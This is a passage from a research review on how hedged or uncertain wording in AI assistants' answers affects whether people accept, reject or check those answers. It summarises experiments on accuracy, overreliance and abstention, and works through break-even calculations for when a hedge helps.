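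First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, a smaller increase that could be due to chance. The improvement came from the questions the AI system got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges followed 52% of its wrong answers, compared with 67% for people who saw no hedges, and they agreed with its right answers about as often. Kim and colleagues had not planned to analyze right and wrong answers separately, so this result is weaker evidence than the rise in overall accuracy.

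Some people would have given the same wrong answers without any help from the AI system, as the first group did 35.3% of the time. The AI's unhedged answers therefore added about 32 percentage points of error, and first-person hedges removed nearly half of that:

$$\frac{67.0-52.2}{67.0-35.3}\approx 47\%$$

By the same calculation, impersonal hedges removed about 22%.

People who saw hedged AI answers did no better than the group that had no AI answers. Almost everyone in that group searched the internet, and they took an average of 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for people who saw unhedged AI answers. We can't conclude much from this about assistants in general, because few people would consult one that was wrong half the time. But it shows how readily an AI answer can replace a search that would have worked better.

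### Doubt that spreads to other answers

Two comparisons in the paper seem to conflict on accuracy. People who saw first-person hedges were more accurate than people who saw none. But within the group that saw them, accuracy was nearly the same on questions with hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged answers (73.6%). The second comparison alone could suggest that hedging did not improve accuracy.

Both results make sense if the hedges also affected how people treated the unhedged answers. The table shows how often each group followed the AI when it was wrong.

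| Group | Wrong answers without a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 67.0% | – |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| First-person hedges | 56.4% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have made people more careful only with the answers that contained them. People who saw these hedges followed unhedged wrong answers as often as people who never saw a hedge. First-person hedges also made people more careful with unhedged answers, which accounted for most of their advantage over impersonal hedges. Each type of hedge was shown to a separate group of about 100 people, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

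One possible reason is that people blamed different things for the uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had hedged, 21% of those who had seen first-person hedges mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who had seen impersonal ones. Participants who had seen impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Unlike a hard question, a limited system gives people a reason to doubt the next answer too, which would also explain why only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

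Kim and colleagues suggest instead that first-person messages are more engaging, which makes a warning stronger. Alternatively, people may give less weight to first-person statements in general. A 2024 article on how people judge each other's statements is titled *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*. The medical experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later work hasn't always described the results accurately. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites Kim and colleagues' experiment, together with one by Xu, Song and Lee, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Kim and colleagues did find higher accuracy, but they didn't measure satisfaction, and none of their trust measures rose significantly. They also placed the hedges at random, so the hedges weren't reliable.

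### Wrong answers without a hedge

Readers tend to treat plain statements as confident ones, including any errors the assistant doesn't hedge. Zhou and colleagues devised a game in which 25 people chose whether to rely on an AI agent's replies about obscure capital cities or look up the answers. The players relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when its reply opened plainly, but about 10% of the time when it opened with doubt.

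Suppose an assistant gives 30 wrong answers and hedges ten of them. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, a reader would follow 18 of the 20 unhedged answers and one of the ten hedged ones. Without any hedges, the reader would have followed 27, so the hedges prevent eight mistakes. Nearly all of the remaining mistakes come from the unhedged answers.

The benefit is much smaller at the rates from the medical experiment. If the reader follows 67% of unhedged errors and 52% of errors with an impersonal hedge, hedging ten of the 30 errors prevents fewer than two mistakes.

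The results of the two experiments probably differ so much because Marvin's users could decline to rely on it and weren't shown an answer that might have convinced them. Participants in the medical experiment had to say yes or no, and the hedged answers they read also argued for their conclusions and cited sources.

In the 50-round version with feedback, people saw Marvin's full answers. Each setting had 25 new participants.

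| Marvin's wording | Score in the first 20 rounds | Score in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers phrased confidently early on | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers phrased doubtfully early on | 66% | 98% |

In a third setting, answers worded confidently were always right and answers worded doubtfully were always wrong. After about 20 rounds, people relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones. Their accuracy over the whole game was 97%.

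Needless hedges hurt scores more than confident errors did at first, but people recovered only from the needless hedges. They followed the confident errors 73% of the time. After seeing those errors, they also became slightly more willing to rely on doubtful answers, all of which were wrong. Perhaps they had stopped believing that Marvin's wording meant anything.

The average user would probably score lower than these participants. The researchers dropped the worst-performing 20% to exclude people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who were trying but misunderstood the hedges. Participants also got feedback after every answer, which few assistants give.

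### The same people in two languages

These experiments were in English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave the same choice, to rely on the AI's answer or look it up, to people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. There were 45 participants for each pair of languages. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, which let the researchers compare the same person's choices in both languages.

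In Japanese, people relied more on every kind of opening that expressed a degree of certainty, including doubtful ones. In French and German, people treated doubtful openings much as they did in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, which makes each hedge less informative. This resembles the earlier finding that people rely more on "I'm pretty sure" when it comes from an agent that usually sounds doubtful.

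An assistant that hedged more in Japanese, to match local habits, might therefore not protect its Japanese-speaking users any better. Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying how often people relied on confident openings by how often a model's confident answers were wrong. The figures in the table are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
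|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident openings | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk per confident answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The model's error rates are out of date, since current models are far more accurate, but the way people responded may have changed less. People who spoke French and English relied on confident openings about equally in both languages. The table seems to show a 12-point gap, but its English figure is an average over all three groups, so the columns aren't a clean comparison between languages.

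The last row also covers only confident answers, which were less common in Japanese. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include a marker of certainty, 59% of its Japanese markers expressed doubt, while 96% of its English markers expressed moderate or strong certainty. Japanese speakers would therefore see fewer confident errors than the table suggests, but they might follow more of the hedged ones. The combined effect is unclear, partly because participants never saw a wrong answer and so never followed one.

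### How much doubt works best

"I'm not sure, but" is a fairly strong hedge. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had people play Codenames, a word-association game, with help from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty in words. Medium uncertainty gave the best results on every measure, including trust, satisfaction and performance in the game.

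This held whether the model was accurate or not. If hedges worked by helping people spot errors, they should have helped more when the model was inaccurate, so the benefit may instead have come from tone. A moderately hedged suggestion may leave players free to use their own judgement without putting them off the suggestion. UC Irvine (2025), by contrast, reports that uncertainty phrasing can help people judge which answers are accurate. If hedging raises trust even when the model is inaccurate, it could also increase overreliance.

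*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident human forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied more, which is mildly encouraging for AI assistants that hedge only some of their answers.

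The levels of uncertainty don't correspond exactly to the phrases in other experiments. The lower willingness to use the system in the medical experiment fits with what Xu and his co-authors found if "I'm not sure, but" counts as high uncertainty, and conflicts with it if the phrase counts as medium.

### A null result from one reading question

Nguyen and Do (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found no benefit from hesitant wording. They gave Vietnamese university students a passage about Hollywood, one question with four options, and an AI answer supporting a wrong option. The answer was worded assertively for 49 students and included phrases such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain" for the other 30.

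| | Assertive answer | Hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the right option | 22 of 49 (45%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Students who chose the AI's wrong option | 17 of 49 (35%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The students who saw the hesitant answer did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people and only one question each, the results are very imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the change in the share of students who followed the AI runs from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 27. The fall of about 15 points in the medical experiment is just inside that range, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

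There may also have been little overreliance to reduce. Another 42 students answered the same question before seeing any AI answer, and 17 of them (40%) chose the same wrong option. Among students who saw the assertive answer straight away, 35% chose it, so the assertive answer doesn't seem to have misled them. Nguyen and Do themselves raise the possibility that students were already ignoring the AI's advice, in which case a hedge couldn't have stopped them from following it.

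But the AI answer clearly could sway people. Among the 42 students who answered before seeing the assertive version, the number choosing the wrong option rose from 17 to 27 after they read it. Oddly, the same text apparently had no influence on the students who saw it from the start. Answering first may have made the 42 students read it more carefully. The groups may also have differed to begin with, since students joined one by clicking the top option in a shuffled list, and the groups ended up uneven in size.

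Nguyen and Do conclude that students read hesitancy as intellectual humility, which made the AI more persuasive. That is possible, but they didn't ask students how they interpreted the wording. Their data are better described as inconclusive than as evidence that hedges fail or backfire.

### What hedging costs the adviser

Companies might avoid hedges that protect users if those hedges also drove users away. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but impersonal ones didn't. Research on human advisers similarly finds that people react differently when advisers doubt themselves than when they say the outcome is uncertain.

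*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. An adviser could therefore seem confident while admitting the outcome was uncertain, as in "I'm confident that there is a 70% chance of a home win".

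Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, which is that people disliked it when advisers who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". People may also dislike this in AI assistants, which often use such words.

These results may not apply to questions of fact. Nobody knows tomorrow's score, so a forecaster who gives a range is being realistic. But the date the Suez Canal opened is known, so any uncertainty about it reflects a gap in the assistant's knowledge. A user who expects the assistant to know the date may take even a well-phrased probability as a sign of ignorance.

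Liking an adviser is also different from taking the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured what people did with advice in 12 further studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, sports fans predicted a result, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's for a cash bonus.

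In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. One reason may be that people can check their own guess against the range. Someone who had predicted 65 points may abandon that guess after seeing that it falls outside the likely range, whereas advice of "45" alone looks like just another opinion.

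Expressing uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people cautious. Ranges made the sports fans more likely to follow advice, whether it was good or poor. A range around a bad estimate could therefore increase overreliance, whereas "I'm not sure, but" reduced it in the medical experiment. Researchers haven't compared the two directly, and the sports fans all made their own guess first, which the medical participants didn't have to do.

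### Two options, four options and what the reader already knows

Kim and colleagues found a benefit with yes-or-no questions, but Nguyen and Do didn't. Nguyen and Do suggest this may be because their question had four options, and we have good reason to expect the number of options to matter.

Consider a reader who knows nothing about the subject, cannot look it up and must choose one of k options. If the AI's answer has probability p and the other options share the rest equally, the AI's answer is still the best choice whenever

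$$p>\frac{1-p}{k-1},\quad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{1}{k}$$

A reader with no other information has reason to switch from an AI's answer only if they think its chance of being right is below 50% on a yes-or-no question, or below 25% on a question with four options. A hedge that lowers the reader's estimate from 80% to 40% is therefore a reason to switch on a yes-or-no question but not on a four-option one. "I'm not sure, but it seems like yes" may not justify switching even on a yes-or-no question, since it still favours yes. People who follow a hedged answer may do so because they have no better information.

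The number of answer options also affects whether people who reject a wrong answer end up with the right one. On a yes-or-no question they always do, but with four options they still have to choose among the remaining three. If a hedge leads 15 of 100 readers to abandon a wrong answer, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points with two options, but by only five with four options if those readers guess.

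If each person answers one question and 30% would be right without a hedge, a study needs roughly 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain in accuracy, and about 1,400 per group for a five-point gain. Studies with four answer options should therefore report how often people followed the AI's wrong answer, as Nguyen and Do did, as well as accuracy.

Marvin's users had a third option, which was to look the answer up. In the rounds with scores, relying on an answer with probability p of being right earned 2p − 1 points on average, and looking it up earned nothing. A reader who took "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to mean a less than 50% chance of being right was therefore right to look the answer up, however little they knew about capital cities. This option makes hedges appear to have a larger effect than they would in a task that forces people to answer.

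Readers who know something about the subject also have their own view to combine with the AI system's answer. In the invented example below, the system answers yes to a yes-or-no question, and the reader thinks such answers are right 80% of the time when plain and 60% when hedged. The reader multiplies the odds from the answer by the odds from their own view, as with the two advisers who had separate evidence. The table shows how likely "yes" then seems to the reader.

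| Reader's own view | After a plain "yes" | After a hedged "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 80%, says yes | 60%, says yes |
| 70% sure it is no | 63%, says yes | 39%, says no |
| 90% sure it is no | 31%, says no | 14%, says no |

The hedge changes the answer only for the reader who is 70% sure of their own answer. It prevents a mistake if the AI is wrong and causes one if the AI is right. A reader with no idea follows the AI whether or not it hedges, and a reader who is 90% sure ignores it in both cases.

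Researchers often choose obscure questions so that participants can't rely on what they already know. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the wording, but it leaves out people who know something about the subject. A hedge may help a nurse reject a wrong answer about a drug she has often given more than it helps a participant reject a wrong answer about the capital of Palau.

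## When hedges make people reject right answers

A hedge can make people accept fewer of an assistant's answers in two ways. It may make them warier of every answer, so they reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. Or it may help them tell which answers are wrong, so they keep accepting the right ones. Researchers call a general tendency to accept or reject advice "response bias" and the ability to tell right advice from wrong "discrimination", a term they also use when describing a model's confidence.

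*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how discrimination (the ability to tell right advice from wrong) and response bias (a general tendency to accept or reject advice) affect the accuracy of people who take advice from an AI system. Better discrimination raises accuracy. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, a neutral response bias is best, so extra wariness helps only people who were too ready to accept advice.

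*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI interfaces in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, so they were more willing to follow advice but hardly better at telling whether it was right. Their share of correct decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, because most of the additional advice they followed was right. A hedge that only makes people less willing to follow advice would lower that share.

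Badly placed hedges don't always make people reject right answers. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, random first-person hedges led people to accept fewer wrong answers but not fewer right ones, perhaps because they could use other sources or their own knowledge.

### How well people judge a model's answers

People are poor at telling from a model's explanation whether its answer is right, even when the model's own confidence is a fairly good guide. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities. They read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the model's answer was right.

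GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are long out of date, so the figures for their own confidence are mainly of historical interest. In the table, a lower ECE means better calibration and a higher AUROC means better discrimination.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
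|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people's AUROC was about 0.6, meaning that a typical participant given one right and one wrong answer would have rated the right one higher only about six times in ten. Ranking the answers by the model's own confidence would have been correct at least seven times in ten. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

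Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were least confident in the answer after "I am not sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase. Length therefore has the opposite effect to a hedge, raising confidence in right and wrong answers alike. If an assistant hedges and then adds several paragraphs of explanation, the added length may offset part of the hedge's effect.

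For the last column of the table, Steyvers and colleagues took the responses they already had and kept only those in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. This link between phrase and confidence existed only in the analysis, although UC Irvine's summary gives the impression that participants saw phrases chosen to match.

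Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to report those results, which inflates the figures. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.694 to 0.649, which was still higher than with ordinary explanations.

Another problem is that the prompts changed more than the opening phrase, because they asked the model to explain why it was unsure. One explanation expressed doubt about option A, the right answer, and ended by giving D as correct. But 81 other people saw versions in which the model had only rewritten its original explanation to sound more or less certain, and the gains were similar.

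In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made them better at recognising doubtful answers, but it didn't make their choices more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace those answers. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

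### Descriptions and hedges in a puzzle

People in a puzzle experiment had more options when an answer was doubtful, because they could ask the AI to explain or undo its move. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has picked. The AI's messages often just repeat the person's description, so they give no sign of a mistake.

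The 210 participants read these exchanges and said whether they would accept the move, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points | 85.5 |
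| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points | 83.3 |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Descriptions and hedges on known errors together cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of right moves. The combination worked about as well as letting them see the board.

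The hedges accounted for only half of the drop in acceptance of wrong moves. Precise descriptions alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, with almost no effect on right ones. Someone who asked for a clockwise spiral can see the mistake when the AI reports placing a counter-clockwise one, however confident it sounds. Adding the hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points and of right moves by five.

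The researchers put these hedges on only about half of the wrong moves, but acceptance of the other wrong moves also fell, from 51% to 37%. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people compare the descriptions with the instructions more carefully.

No real assistant could hedge only its wrong answers, because it would have to know which ones were wrong. The researchers therefore also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough over different pieces. The wording was the same as before, and the AI sounded about equally unsure. But people accepted far fewer right moves and more wrong ones than when only errors were hedged.

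Of the 42 moves with these hedges, 29 were wrong, a hedge precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have done almost as well, because the AI was wrong on about 64% of all the moves in the study. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the 13 right moves with a hedge but only from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, perhaps because the descriptions had already led people to reject many of them. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

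Compared with descriptions alone, hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty made the AI sound much less confident, but they didn't significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong moves, or how well people told the two apart. People were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with hedges on known errors, and that difference was significant.

### When a hedge does more good than harm

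A hedge prevents some mistakes and causes others, so its value depends on how often the hedged answer is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. We can estimate a break-even point from Poelitz and colleagues' figures, though they don't calculate one themselves.

Suppose that a hedge cuts acceptance of wrong answers by a and of right answers by b. Following a wrong answer costs L, rejecting a right one costs G, and q is the hedge precision. The average benefit of hedging one answer is then

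$$q\,aL-(1-q)\,bG$$

The first term is the harm that the hedge prevents when the answer is wrong, and the second is the harm that it causes when the answer is right. The hedge pays when the first is larger, which means that

$$q>\frac{bG}{aL+bG}$$

In the puzzle, the model's own hedges cut acceptance by 15.8 points on wrong moves and about 37 points on right ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the hedge precision must exceed

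$$\frac{0.37}{0.158+0.37}\approx 0.70$$

The observed precision was 0.69 (29 of the 42 hedged answers were wrong), so the hedges would have prevented almost as many errors as they caused. For an average participant, they would have prevented 29 × 0.158 ≈ 4.6 wrong acceptances and caused 13 × 0.37 ≈ 4.8 wrong rejections.

The margin is too small to show whether the hedges were worthwhile, and the inputs are uncertain. The fall of 15.8 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the fall of 37 points comes from only 13 moves. If the true effect on wrong moves was 25 points, the threshold would be 60% and the hedges would have been worthwhile, but the threshold would be 88% if the effect was 5 points.

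The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm comes from following a wrong answer relative to rejecting a right one. The table varies only this ratio and keeps the same two effects.

| Cost of following a wrong answer, compared with rejecting a right one | Hedge precision needed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 82% |
| The same | 70% |
| Twice as much | 54% |
| Five times as much | 32% |
| Ten times as much | 19% |

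Even poorly placed hedges may be worth having for a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could do serious harm and checking a right one takes a minute. They are harder to justify for trivia, where accepting a wrong answer matters about as much as rejecting a right one.

Rejecting a right move in the puzzle may also have done little harm. Participants who saw the model's own hedges accepted 54% of moves and asked the AI to undo 17%. For the rest, they asked for an explanation or gave a more specific instruction. Asking an unnecessary question takes less time than undoing a right move, so treating all rejections as equally harmful probably makes the hedges look worse than they were.

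Accurate assistants face a harder problem, because most of their answers are right and a hedge is therefore more likely to land on a right one. In a test on the original game, a rule that hedged GPT-4.1's more uncertain half of moves would have caught 57% of its wrong moves and 46% of its right ones. If 64% of moves are wrong, as in the experiment, such a rule has a precision of 69%. If only 10% are wrong, its precision is

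$$\frac{0.1\times 0.57}{0.1\times 0.57+0.9\times 0.46}\approx 12\%$$

At that precision, hedges do more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is at least about 17 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. So as assistants make fewer errors, their hedges need to separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately to remain worthwhile.

The rule leaves out any effect on answers without a hedge, and it treats a and b as fixed, though they may change with experience. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people who used an AI system repeatedly learned to adjust for misleading confidence signals. In its model, people update both their general trust in the system and how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Someone who kept finding that hedged answers were right might start to ignore the hedges, which would shrink both the harm and the benefit. But this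 requires users to find out which answers were right, and they often don't.

### Warnings, highlights and hints

Hedging is one of several ways to discourage people from accepting wrong answers, and the others can also discourage them from accepting right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three of these methods in an experiment with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Half of the advice was wrong.

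One group saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third saw an argument for the answer but had to work out which option it supported. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
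|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people warier in general. It cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, although only the first drop was statistically significant. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. One problem may be that a model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have fitted equally well, so highlighting can mark a choice of phrasing rather than a likely error.

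Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. This is surprising because a warning that never changes can't show which answers are wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the question, which helps when they can work out the answer themselves.

The result is fragile, though. Each person answered only two logic questions, and the final answers were no more accurate with the disclaimer than without it. The ratio can also make poor use of advice look good. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2, better than any group in the table, despite rejecting 90% of the right advice. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a permanent warning.

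The disclaimer's advantage didn't carry over to a second task, in which the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. None of the three methods significantly improved the ratio there. Highlighting reduced how often people adopted the advice almost in full, from 47% to 30% for good advice and from 32% to 23% for bad advice.

In a larger experiment, however, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI more when it marked uncertainty word by word. The marks didn't seem to make them better at detecting errors. They may have reassured people about the unmarked words or made the system seem careful.

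### Withholding the answer

An assistant can also leave out a doubtful claim or make it vaguer instead of hedging it. If it wasn't sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, it could say only that the canal opened in the nineteenth century. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 people, using AI answers that contained some false claims. People trusted the AI more when the researchers removed the false claims or made them vague than when they highlighted them, and thought the answers were just as good. However, human annotators had identified the errors, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could decide what to hide. It also measured trust, which may not match what people do with an answer.

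In the break-even rule, withholding an answer is like a hedge that cuts acceptance to zero. Without hedges, people in the puzzle accepted 57% of the wrong moves that the model was unsure about and 87% of the right ones. If withholding a right move costs as much as rejecting it, the precision needed is

$$\frac{0.87}{0.57+0.87}\approx 60\%$$

The model's 69% would have exceeded this threshold, so withholding those moves would have been better than hedging them. But withholding moves at random would also have been better, because 64% of all moves were wrong. The result therefore reflects how badly the AI played more than the merits of abstention.

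Abstention may also change how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got advice every time. The other group twice saw "No advice available". This group began the task expecting the AI to advise only when its input seemed useful, but the researchers chose at random when to withhold advice. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

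| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 points among self-rated experts. Acceptance fell by five points among everyone else, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. People's ratings of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, while the accuracy of their first answers did not.

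Abstention seems to have raised the experts' acceptance of advice mainly by preventing a decline. Among experts whose first answer was poor, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Acceptance among those who sometimes got no advice rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own judgement. Experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort than other experts (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), while non-experts reported the same effort in both groups. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions, so the ratings can't be used to tell what caused the change.

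The advice always recommended one of two good options, so accepting it was never a mistake. The experiment could therefore detect underreliance but not overreliance. If abstention makes experts more receptive to advice in general, it may also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

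## Whether people check an answer after reading a hedge

A reader who knows nothing about a subject has little reason to reject a hedged answer unless they can find a better one. Much of the benefit of a hedge may therefore come from prompting the reader to look the answer up.

Checking takes effort, though, and it doesn't always find the mistake. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability q, a check catches the error with probability d, following the error costs L and checking costs c. On average, checking is worthwhile when

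$$q\,d\,L>c$$

If a check takes two minutes and an error would waste 20 minutes, a reader should check when they think the chance of an error is above 10%, assuming the check always catches errors. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is 20%. A hedge that raises the reader's estimate from 5% to 15% would therefore justify the first check but not the second.

### What users type after an uncertain answer

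Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity between 2023 and 2025 that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model classified the users' messages as checking if they asked for a source or said "Are you sure?", challenging if they disputed the answer or offered a different one, and accepting if they simply carried on.

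The main analysis covers the 368,644 pairs in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. The table compares answers that contained uncertainty language, such as "may be", with answers that didn't. The ratios adjust for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and how far into the conversation it came. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

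| Type of conversation | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The ratio of 1.10 means users made 10% more checks for every answer they accepted when the answers contained uncertainty language. Suppose 1,000 answers without uncertainty language led to 713 acceptances, 120 checks and 167 challenges. The split between checks and challenges is invented, but their total matches the 28.7% in the study. With uncertainty language, 1,000 similar answers would lead to about 700 acceptances, 130 checks and 170 challenges. The overall differences are too consistent to be chance, but they amount to only about 13 more checks or challenges per 1,000 answers.

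In technical help, users accepted answers slightly more often when the answers contained uncertainty language. They checked these answers 1.3 percentage points more often, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and challenged them 2.9 points less often. Overall, users checked or challenged these answers about 1.5 points less often.

Other features of an answer were more strongly associated with checking. The ratio was 1.23 when the assistant suggested consulting a source or an expert, and 1.73 when the answer contained a web address, though the second figure comes from a model with coarser adjustments.

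These ratios don't establish that hedges cause people to check. Assistants may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, and users might question those answers however they were worded. The kind of answer could also explain both the hedge and the reply. In technical help, for example, users tend to ask a follow-up question when told "the fault may be in the driver", but complain when given a block of code that fails. Biswas and Lin also tested each feature of an answer separately, so some of the association could be due to disclaimers or other wording that often appears with hedges.

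The records don't include clicks or web searches. Someone who looks up the opening date of the Suez Canal, finds that the assistant was right and asks another question about the canal is counted as accepting the answer. Someone who finds an error and replies with a correction is counted as challenging it. If they don't reply, the answer isn't in the data. Most people surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they checked answers by searching online or looking at sources, so the records probably miss most checking. They do include requests for the assistant to check its answer, but it may repeat its mistake.

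Users may also have had few links to follow. Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The phrase detector was right about such appeals only two-thirds of the time, and the exported records may have lost some sources that users saw on screen, but neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference.

### Where the uncertainty appears

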